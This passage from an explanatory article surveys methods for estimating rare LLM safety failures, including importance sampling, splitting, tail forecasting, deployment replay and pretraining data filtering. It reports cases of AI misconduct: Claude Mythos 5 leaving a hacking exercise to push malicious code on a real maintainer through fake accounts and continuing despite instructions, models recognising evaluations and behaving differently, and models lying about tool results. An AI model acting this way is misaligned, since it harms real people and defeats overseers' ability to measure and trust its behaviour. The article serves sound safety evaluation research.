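|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not used | 49.99% | not used |
| List of steps | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Story | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.8 |

With the good proposal, about 500 of 1,000 answers are violations, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate. A tester who took 1,000 answers from the original model would see no violations 90 percent of the time.

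Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by shifting the original model's internal activations so that they refused less often. They also blended in the original model's probabilities, which keeps the importance weights moderate and ensures the proposal can produce everything the original can. On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with estimates from plain sampling of 10,000. Across their tests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000.

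For much lower rates, there was little to check the estimates against. Even 10,000 plain answers to a request will probably contain no violations at such rates, and the comparison left out requests whose answers contained none. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting.

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can be far off for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. This case is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common enough that a claim about a kind of request should be based on an average over many wordings.

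### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The poor proposal in the table produces violations as often as the good one, but nearly all of them are lists of steps. In 90 percent of runs with 1,000 answers, it produces no stories, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other runs it produces one story, whose weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 0.00082, eight times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but almost every individual run is wrong, usually making the model look safer than it is.

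The standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't reveal the problem. It is (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted violations that would give the same precision, and a low value indicates that a few large weights dominate. In a run without stories, all 500 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 500, the best possible value. More generally, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights observed in a sample can't show that the proposal covers failures outside the sample.

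They also split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance / (true rate)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are violations. D is a chi-square divergence that measures how far the proposal changes the proportions of the different violations. It is zero if the proposal raises all their probabilities by the same factor. Both proposals in the example have an r of about 0.5. For the good one, D is zero and the standard error is 3 percent of the true rate. For the poor one, D is about 3,200 and the standard error is 253 percent, hardly better than the 316 percent of plain sampling.

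Liu, Didier and colleagues showed a similar failure on a small story-writing model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They used Angell's method to estimate how often the model wrote a highly toxic story, and the error was 3 percent. When they reused the same outputs with a looser definition of toxicity, the estimate was 1.2 in 10,000 and the true rate was about 2.9 in 10,000, an error of 58 percent. The estimate was too low because the proposal favoured stories that met the original definition. A developer who broadens its safety rules therefore has to build a new proposal.

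### Events rarer than one in a million

Angell's method uses examples of violations to choose the proposal, and these are hard to get when violations are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model towards something related to the violation that is easier to measure. For example, if the violation is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, training could favour any deletion command, even without the permissions. A target that is too broad wastes samples, but one that is too narrow can make the proposal miss whole kinds of failure. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when the observed sample weights become too uneven.

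The method is intended for agents, but it was tested on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of one particular token. Adding up the chance of the token's first appearance at each position gives a precise estimate of its true probability, even at 1 in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens from GPT-2 for 95 percent of estimates to be within a factor of ten, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The method used over 800 times less computation on average, including the training of the proposal.

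For more common events, training a proposal takes more computation than it saves. When the event was three words in a fixed order, with a probability of 0.26 percent, the method used about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. It used roughly the same amount as plain sampling when the probability was 3 in 100,000, and 35 times less when it was 1 in 800,000. No experiment has yet shown that the method works for long sequences of actions by an agent.

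### Splitting

Splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely steps. It needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to a violation. If L₁ to L_K are rising levels of this score, and reaching L_K is the violation, then

P(violation) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach L_K, given L_(K−1))

Adaptive multilevel splitting might start with 1,000 random cases and set the first level at their median score. It discards the lower half, replaces them with copies of the survivors, alters the copies slightly at random, and repeats. If the cases reach a violation after 20 halvings, the estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million, using tens of thousands of evaluations. The random alterations must keep the cases representative of everything above the current level, or the estimate will be biased.

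Splitting can estimate the probability of rare inputs as well as rare outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem of estimating what share of random inputs make a model pick a given next token when it always picks the most likely one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to this problem. Text is hard to alter slightly, so they altered the model's internal activations and scored them by the margin between the target token and the most likely other token. Some of the altered activations may not correspond to any possible text, and the result depends on an assumed distribution of activations. The models had only one to four layers, far fewer than chatbots typically have.

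To estimate how often rare violations occur, Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel and copy the ones that seem likely to end in a violation. Suppose 100 half-written answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The method makes 50 copies in total of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The original model then finishes every answer separately. If five of the copies become violations and no other answers do, the estimated violation rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

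This method needs no proposal model, and its estimate is unbiased no matter how it groups the answers. The outputs also remain usable if the definition of a violation changes. In the test with the looser definition of toxicity, the error stayed at 1 to 2 percent for the versions that grouped the stories by the model's activations.

Precision depends heavily on the grouping. For one story prompt with a violation rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best grouping was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many outputs. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less precise than plain sampling, because the start of a story is a weak predictor of how it ends. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate. Angell's method had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000 on this prompt, compared with about 2.9 for plain sampling of the same size.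 Its 10- to 20-fold saving therefore does not carry over to every task.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that repeatedly cuts off a finished answer at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method gave accurate estimates for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

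### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer may have tested 1,000 prompts and want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, answer this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They first estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, and transform it into a score:

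ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a nearly straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) converts it back into a probability.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line means that it will shrink by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have a p of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 should have a p of about 2 percent.

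Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts with prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

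The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller experiment estimated p by sampling answers repeatedly and checking them for a keyword. Three times out of four, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50 percent.

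The highest p is not a violation rate. To forecast the chance of at least one violation when n prompts get one answer each, Jones and colleagues draw n probabilities, using the test data for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for extreme ones, and calculate

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and assumed that later prompts would come from the same source. They also assumed that the worst prompts would continue a trend visible among the others. A secret phrase that always triggers a violation would break that assumption, because no ordinary prompt would come close to it. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low before training may still be too low afterwards.

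Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities for a forecast of this kind. They estimated p for 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, then used 30 percent of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups, which makes the forecast easier than one for new requests.

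### Scoring the estimates

Which estimation method ranks best depends on how researchers score the errors. A common choice is the relative squared error, (estimate/true rate − 1)². A method that always returns zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. For safety, the estimate of zero is the worse mistake, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Yang and colleagues instead use the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/true rate) and report its 95th percentile over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95 percent of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate, and an estimate of zero has infinite error.

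Parulekar and Liu wanted a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate q and an estimate p, their loss is

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and the factor in front makes the same relative error count about equally at every rate. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so nobody can improve their expected score by reporting anything but their best estimate. When α is 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate both give a loss of about 3.0 (ignoring ε). When α is 2, the loss is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate.

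Parulekar and Liu found that whether their splitting method did better than QLD depended on α. QLD is an older method that recombines parts of observed activations and tends to overestimate. With α at 1.5, splitting did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. With α at 2, QLD did better because that setting penalizes overestimates less.

Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens in these tests. Wu and Hilton had found that it had lower average losses than QLD, but they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities. A developer can't make that adjustment because a real model's true violation rate is unknown.

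### Choosing a method and checking the result

| What is rare | Without access to the weights | With access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, at rates above about 1 in 10,000 | Plain repeated sampling | Plain or importance sampling |
| Outputs, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | An upper bound from clean answers | Importance sampling or splitting |
| Outputs, below 1 in a million | An upper bound, usually far above the true rate | A trained proposal, so far tested only on small models and short outputs |
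| Inputs that are the extreme of a visible trend | A forecast from repeated sampling | A forecast from importance sampling |
| Isolated inputs | A search for attacks, which gives no rate | Splitting or importance sampling over inputs, so far tested only on very small models |

An estimate that is probably within a factor of ten of the true violation rate can support a claim that the rate is below an acceptable limit if that limit is a hundred times the estimate, but it can't show that a new training method halved the rate. Each checkpoint also needs its own proposal model, because safety training may remove violations written as lists of steps and leave those written as stories.

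Before relying on an estimate, a developer should check the following:

- *Agreement with counting.* The method should match plain sampling on an easier version of the problem, such as a looser safety rule or prompts with higher rates.
- *Agreement between different proposals or groupings.* New sampling seeds alone are not enough. Five runs with the poor proposal in the example would all miss the stories about 61 percent of the time.
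- *The weights of known violations.* If red teamers or users have found violations by other means, the developer can calculate p(x)/q(x) for each of them. A single story from any source would have revealed the poor proposal, because its weight is 20,000 times that of a list.
- *The grader's false alarms.* People should read the flagged answers with the largest weights. In the example, a refusal that the grader mistook for a violation would have a weight of about 2, and one such mistake in 1,000 answers would raise the estimate to more than 20 times the true rate.
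- *Forecasts on held-out prompts.* The developer should fit the line to some of the prompts and predict the worst of the rest, with all rewordings of a request on the same side of the split.

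## From rates in tests to rates in use

Suppose the developer enlarges its test until it knows almost exactly that its new model violates on 5 percent of the harmful prompts. It still doesn't know how often the model will violate in use, because most users send other kinds of message. The rate in use is an average over all of them:

rate in use = Σ over kinds of message of (share of messages × violation rate on that kind)

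Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is a harmful request like those in the test, and both models also violate on 1 in a million ordinary messages. The new model's rate in use is then about 6 per million, and the old model's is about 9. But if harmful requests make up 1 message in 1,000, the new model's rate is about 51 per million. A more precise test would not show how common harmful requests are in use.

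The shares also change after release because users adapt. People reword the requests that a model refuses, and when someone finds a wording that works, others copy it. An agent's tools may also differ from those in the test. Tests often use a simplified stand-in for web search or a file system, while real searches time out or return odd results, and real file systems contain files that somebody needs. Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

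### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer to the problem of unrepresentative inputs is to test a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
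2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader count each known kind. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

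For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent) and the existing tests in 7 (54 percent).

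That comparison is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. The 13 cases are spread over three releases, and only four belong to GPT-5.4, the one with blinded forecasts. The five cases where the simulation was right and the existing tests were wrong come from only two categories. Three of them were about extremism, where the existing tests had found no unsafe answers from any model and so gave no basis for predicting the direction of change. The 13 cases also include only large changes, which nobody can identify before release. Over all 27 cases, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing tests 16.

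Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
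| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The data did not support it (P = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It tended to do better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (8 of 11 such categories), but not where the rate had changed less (3 of 9).

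The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most influence, so a few categories decided the result. Fabricated facts alone set the simulation back by more than its whole deficit, while lying about tools helped it by nearly as much. The researchers had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method, and they deserve some credit for correcting it.

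The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was about 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and 12 of the 20 were too low. If every forecast had been multiplied by four, it would have matched or exceeded the actual rate in 19 categories, all except calculator hacking. A developer could add a safety margin like this, but a margin chosen from one release may not be enough for the next.

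### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to separate two sources of error. This made the inputs correct, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real system. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated the answers, which they have since fixed.

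That is encouraging, but the figure of 2.5 applies to a change between two fairly similar chatbots. A model with new abilities could attract uses that don't appear in old conversations. The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show how users respond to the new model. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The data exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. People with something to hide may well be more likely to use temporary chats or opt out.

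A forecast that matches the later rate doesn't show that the grader is accurate, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader missed half of all violations both before and after release, the forecast could still match the later rate exactly.

Even in real use, violation rates don't give a clean comparison of two models. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to the system prompt explain part of this variation, and changes in what people ask may explain some of the rest. A fall in violations after a release is therefore weak evidence that a new training method reduced them, unless the developer runs both models over the same period on randomly assigned users.

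Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the imitator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A stronger judge might still tell the sessions apart.

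OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The forecast for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a behaviour at that rate would appear only about once. Extrapolation might make it possible to estimate the rates of rarer behaviours, but only for failures that the old conversations can provoke.

### A version for outsiders

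Only the company that runs a chatbot has access to its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same procedure with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the results with rates in private data.

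The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11, which is too rough to confirm a modest improvement. In the main study, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

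Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When this reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that simulates high-stakes situations, and their order is almost the same in both (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as overcompliance and invented facts. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

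### When the model recognises the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as real use or evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones, compared with 99 to 100 percent of sessions from conventional tests. The fact that a model can recognise a test when asked doesn't prove that it acts on that recognition. But in tests for scheming, the model mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8 percent of sessions, compared with 0.018 percent in real use.

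An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how test recognition can confuse comparisons between models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

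Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises for the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. With at least 300 runs per model, chance can't explain a fall of that size.

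However, the later models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment, because the newer models may have been better at spotting the test.

A simple model shows how much recognition it would take to explain a fall. Suppose the old model never recognises the test, the new one does so in a share s of runs, and it never violates in those. If training changed nothing else, then

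new observed rate = (1 − s) × old observed rate

Test recognition could explain the fall from 60 to 0.3 percent only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in 99.5 percent of runs. For Opus 5, the figure is 98.3 percent. The announced fall from 8 to 5 percent would require recognition in only 37.5 percent of runs. Test recognition therefore casts most doubt on modest improvements, although a model that recognises nearly every test could also produce a large one.

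Measuring s is difficult because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent in its unprompted reasoning. But the question may have prompted the suspicion. Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentioned a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may still have recognised the test in some of those runs, and the exercises that remain may not be typical.

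A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave *worse* than it would in use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated during the original incident.

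They also found that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to its actions. They replayed the incident with up to 16 additions to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asks models what they would do could miss this behavior.

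### Anthropic's position and METR's review

After investigating similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic argued that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that its released products have safeguards that were missing in those incidents. Both points are reasonable. The 60 percent comes from exercises that began after earlier attempts had failed, with safeguards off, so it does not estimate the rate in use. But when Mythos 5 did not attack, the reason was mostly a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, so it might attack more often where the tools make attacking easier.

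XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether training or test recognition explains the newer models' better behaviour. But AISI itself concludes only that its evidence can't separate the two.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much broader claim about use, concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. The argument uses several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across all settings is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

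In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

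The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Limited capability is in some ways a stronger basis than good behaviour in tests for claiming that a model will be safe in use, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if its behaviour changes after release. But the argument must be made again for each more capable model, and it fails if a model hides what it can do.

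### From a rate to violations per day

A rate that sounds negligible can still mean many violations on a popular service:

expected violations per day = violation rate × outputs per day

Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day. The measured rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's floor and two lower rates would then mean:

| Rate | Expected violations per day |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts, 322.3 per 100,000 | 322,300 |
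| Calculator hacking as forecast, 1.7 per 100,000 | 1,700 |
| Calculator hacking in use, 35.2 per 100,000 | 35,200 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, 15.9 per 100,000 | 15,900 |
| The simulation's floor, 1 in 200,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 |

A behaviour at the floor could therefore occur 500 times a day without being reliably forecast. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm, since 500 needless searches are a nuisance but 500 sets of usable instructions for a weapon would be a disaster. Even at a rate of 1 in a billion, the service would average three violations a month, with a 95 percent chance of at least one in a given month.

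Growth in use can also cancel an improvement. At the rates in use given at the start of this section, the developer's old model would produce about 900 violations a day and its new one about 600. If the new model receives twice as many messages of every kind, it will produce about 1,200.

If a service gives 100 million answers a day, its violation rate must be at most 1 in 100 million to keep the expected number of violations to one a day. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by counting violations takes about 300 million independent answers with no violations, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

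## How strong the evidence for filtering methods is

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it, or they can screen prompts and answers while people use the finished model. Both approaches have impressive published results. But repeating a test of a pretraining filter requires pretraining another model, whereas any number of filters that screen a finished model can be tested on the same recorded answers.

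### Removing biology from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology relevant to weapons from 550 billion tokens of training text, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their filter has two stages. The first picks out every document that contains at least two of 6,178 blocklisted technical terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the second, a small language model, trained partly on papers that experts had labelled, selects which of those documents to remove. The "strong" filter removes everything the first stage picks out. The "weak" filter does the same for most of the training but uses both stages for the last 50 billion tokens.

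The researchers compared these models with one trained on unfiltered text and with copies of that unfiltered model after circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen topics.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they did not show the model the list of options and took the option to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

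| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the strong filter, the scores fell by 7.6 and 11.9 points. The standard errors from the choice of questions are only about 2.3 and 2.0 points, so there is good evidence for the checkpoint claim that this filtered model knows less of this biology than this unfiltered one. However, this claim is about knowledge rather than violations, since a correct answer to a harmless exam question breaks no safety rule, and the researchers didn't train these models to hold conversations.

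### Further training as a test

Filtering matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can fine-tune such a model to undo its safety training. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier defences consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their own models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, and the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout.

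The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, which is not a known limit. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one, an attack that directly alters the model's internal activations. That attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the answer options were hidden, so the researchers suspect it taught the model to guess better rather than restoring its knowledge.

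Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When given a paper's abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped in that test, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

### One pretraining run per condition

The error bars in *Deep Ignorance* show variation across repeated attacks. The researchers ran each attack on the prompt or the activations three times and fine-tuned each model four times. But their list of released models contains only one model per condition, and they don't report repeating pretraining with different seeds, so the error bars don't include variation between pretraining runs.

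Four filtered models provide some indirect evidence about that variation. They used different combinations of the strong and weak filters, and all scored well below the unfiltered model, at 34.0 to 36.8 percent on the first test and 24.4 to 26.8 percent on the second. This is reassuring, although the four models appear to come from only two filtered pretraining runs, each finished in two ways.

The scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, are less reassuring. The unfiltered model scored 47.1 percent, and the four filtered models scored between 47.3 and 54.1 percent. Removing biology text is unlikely to improve word prediction by 7 points, so scores can evidently shift that much for other reasons, such as the replacement documents or randomness in training.

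With one run per condition, chance could plausibly explain the 11.9-point fall only if the standard deviation between runs were at least 4.3 points. For the 7.6-point fall, 2.7 points would be enough. The mechanism is also obvious, since a model can hardly learn facts missing from its training text. Together, these are good evidence for the method claim that filtering reduces this kind of knowledge, but not for the exact size of the reduction. The differences between the strong and weak filters are small enough to be due to chance.

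More runs would settle the matter, but each takes about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 processors. Five runs with the filter and five without would take seven weeks on that cluster. The usual way to save compute is to repeat only the post-training, but that doesn't help because the filtering happens before there is a base model for the runs to share.

Smaller models are a realistic alternative. Training a model with 521 million weights on 20 tokens per weight takes roughly a thousandth of the computation. Ten such runs would give a direct estimate of the variation between runs, at least at that size.

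### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of about this size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Such models are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either read them without learning to predict them or saw a placeholder in their place.

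They measured the effect as a slowdown in computation. With placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line, which makes it less certain than it looks. Under their training recipe, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so 1/7,000 of the computation corresponds to a model with about 22 million weights, well below the size of their smallest model. The effect itself is hard to doubt, since the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

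Rathi and Radford mention repeated seeds only for a later experiment, in which they trained models to refuse medical questions. But filtering worked at every model size, and it worked better on larger models. A consistent trend across separately trained models is a partial substitute for repeated runs. It supports a claim about the method's effect on medical knowledge, but it doesn't show how much two models of the same size would differ.

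Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used document filtering as the baseline in *DETER*. Their method also filters the text, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
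|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
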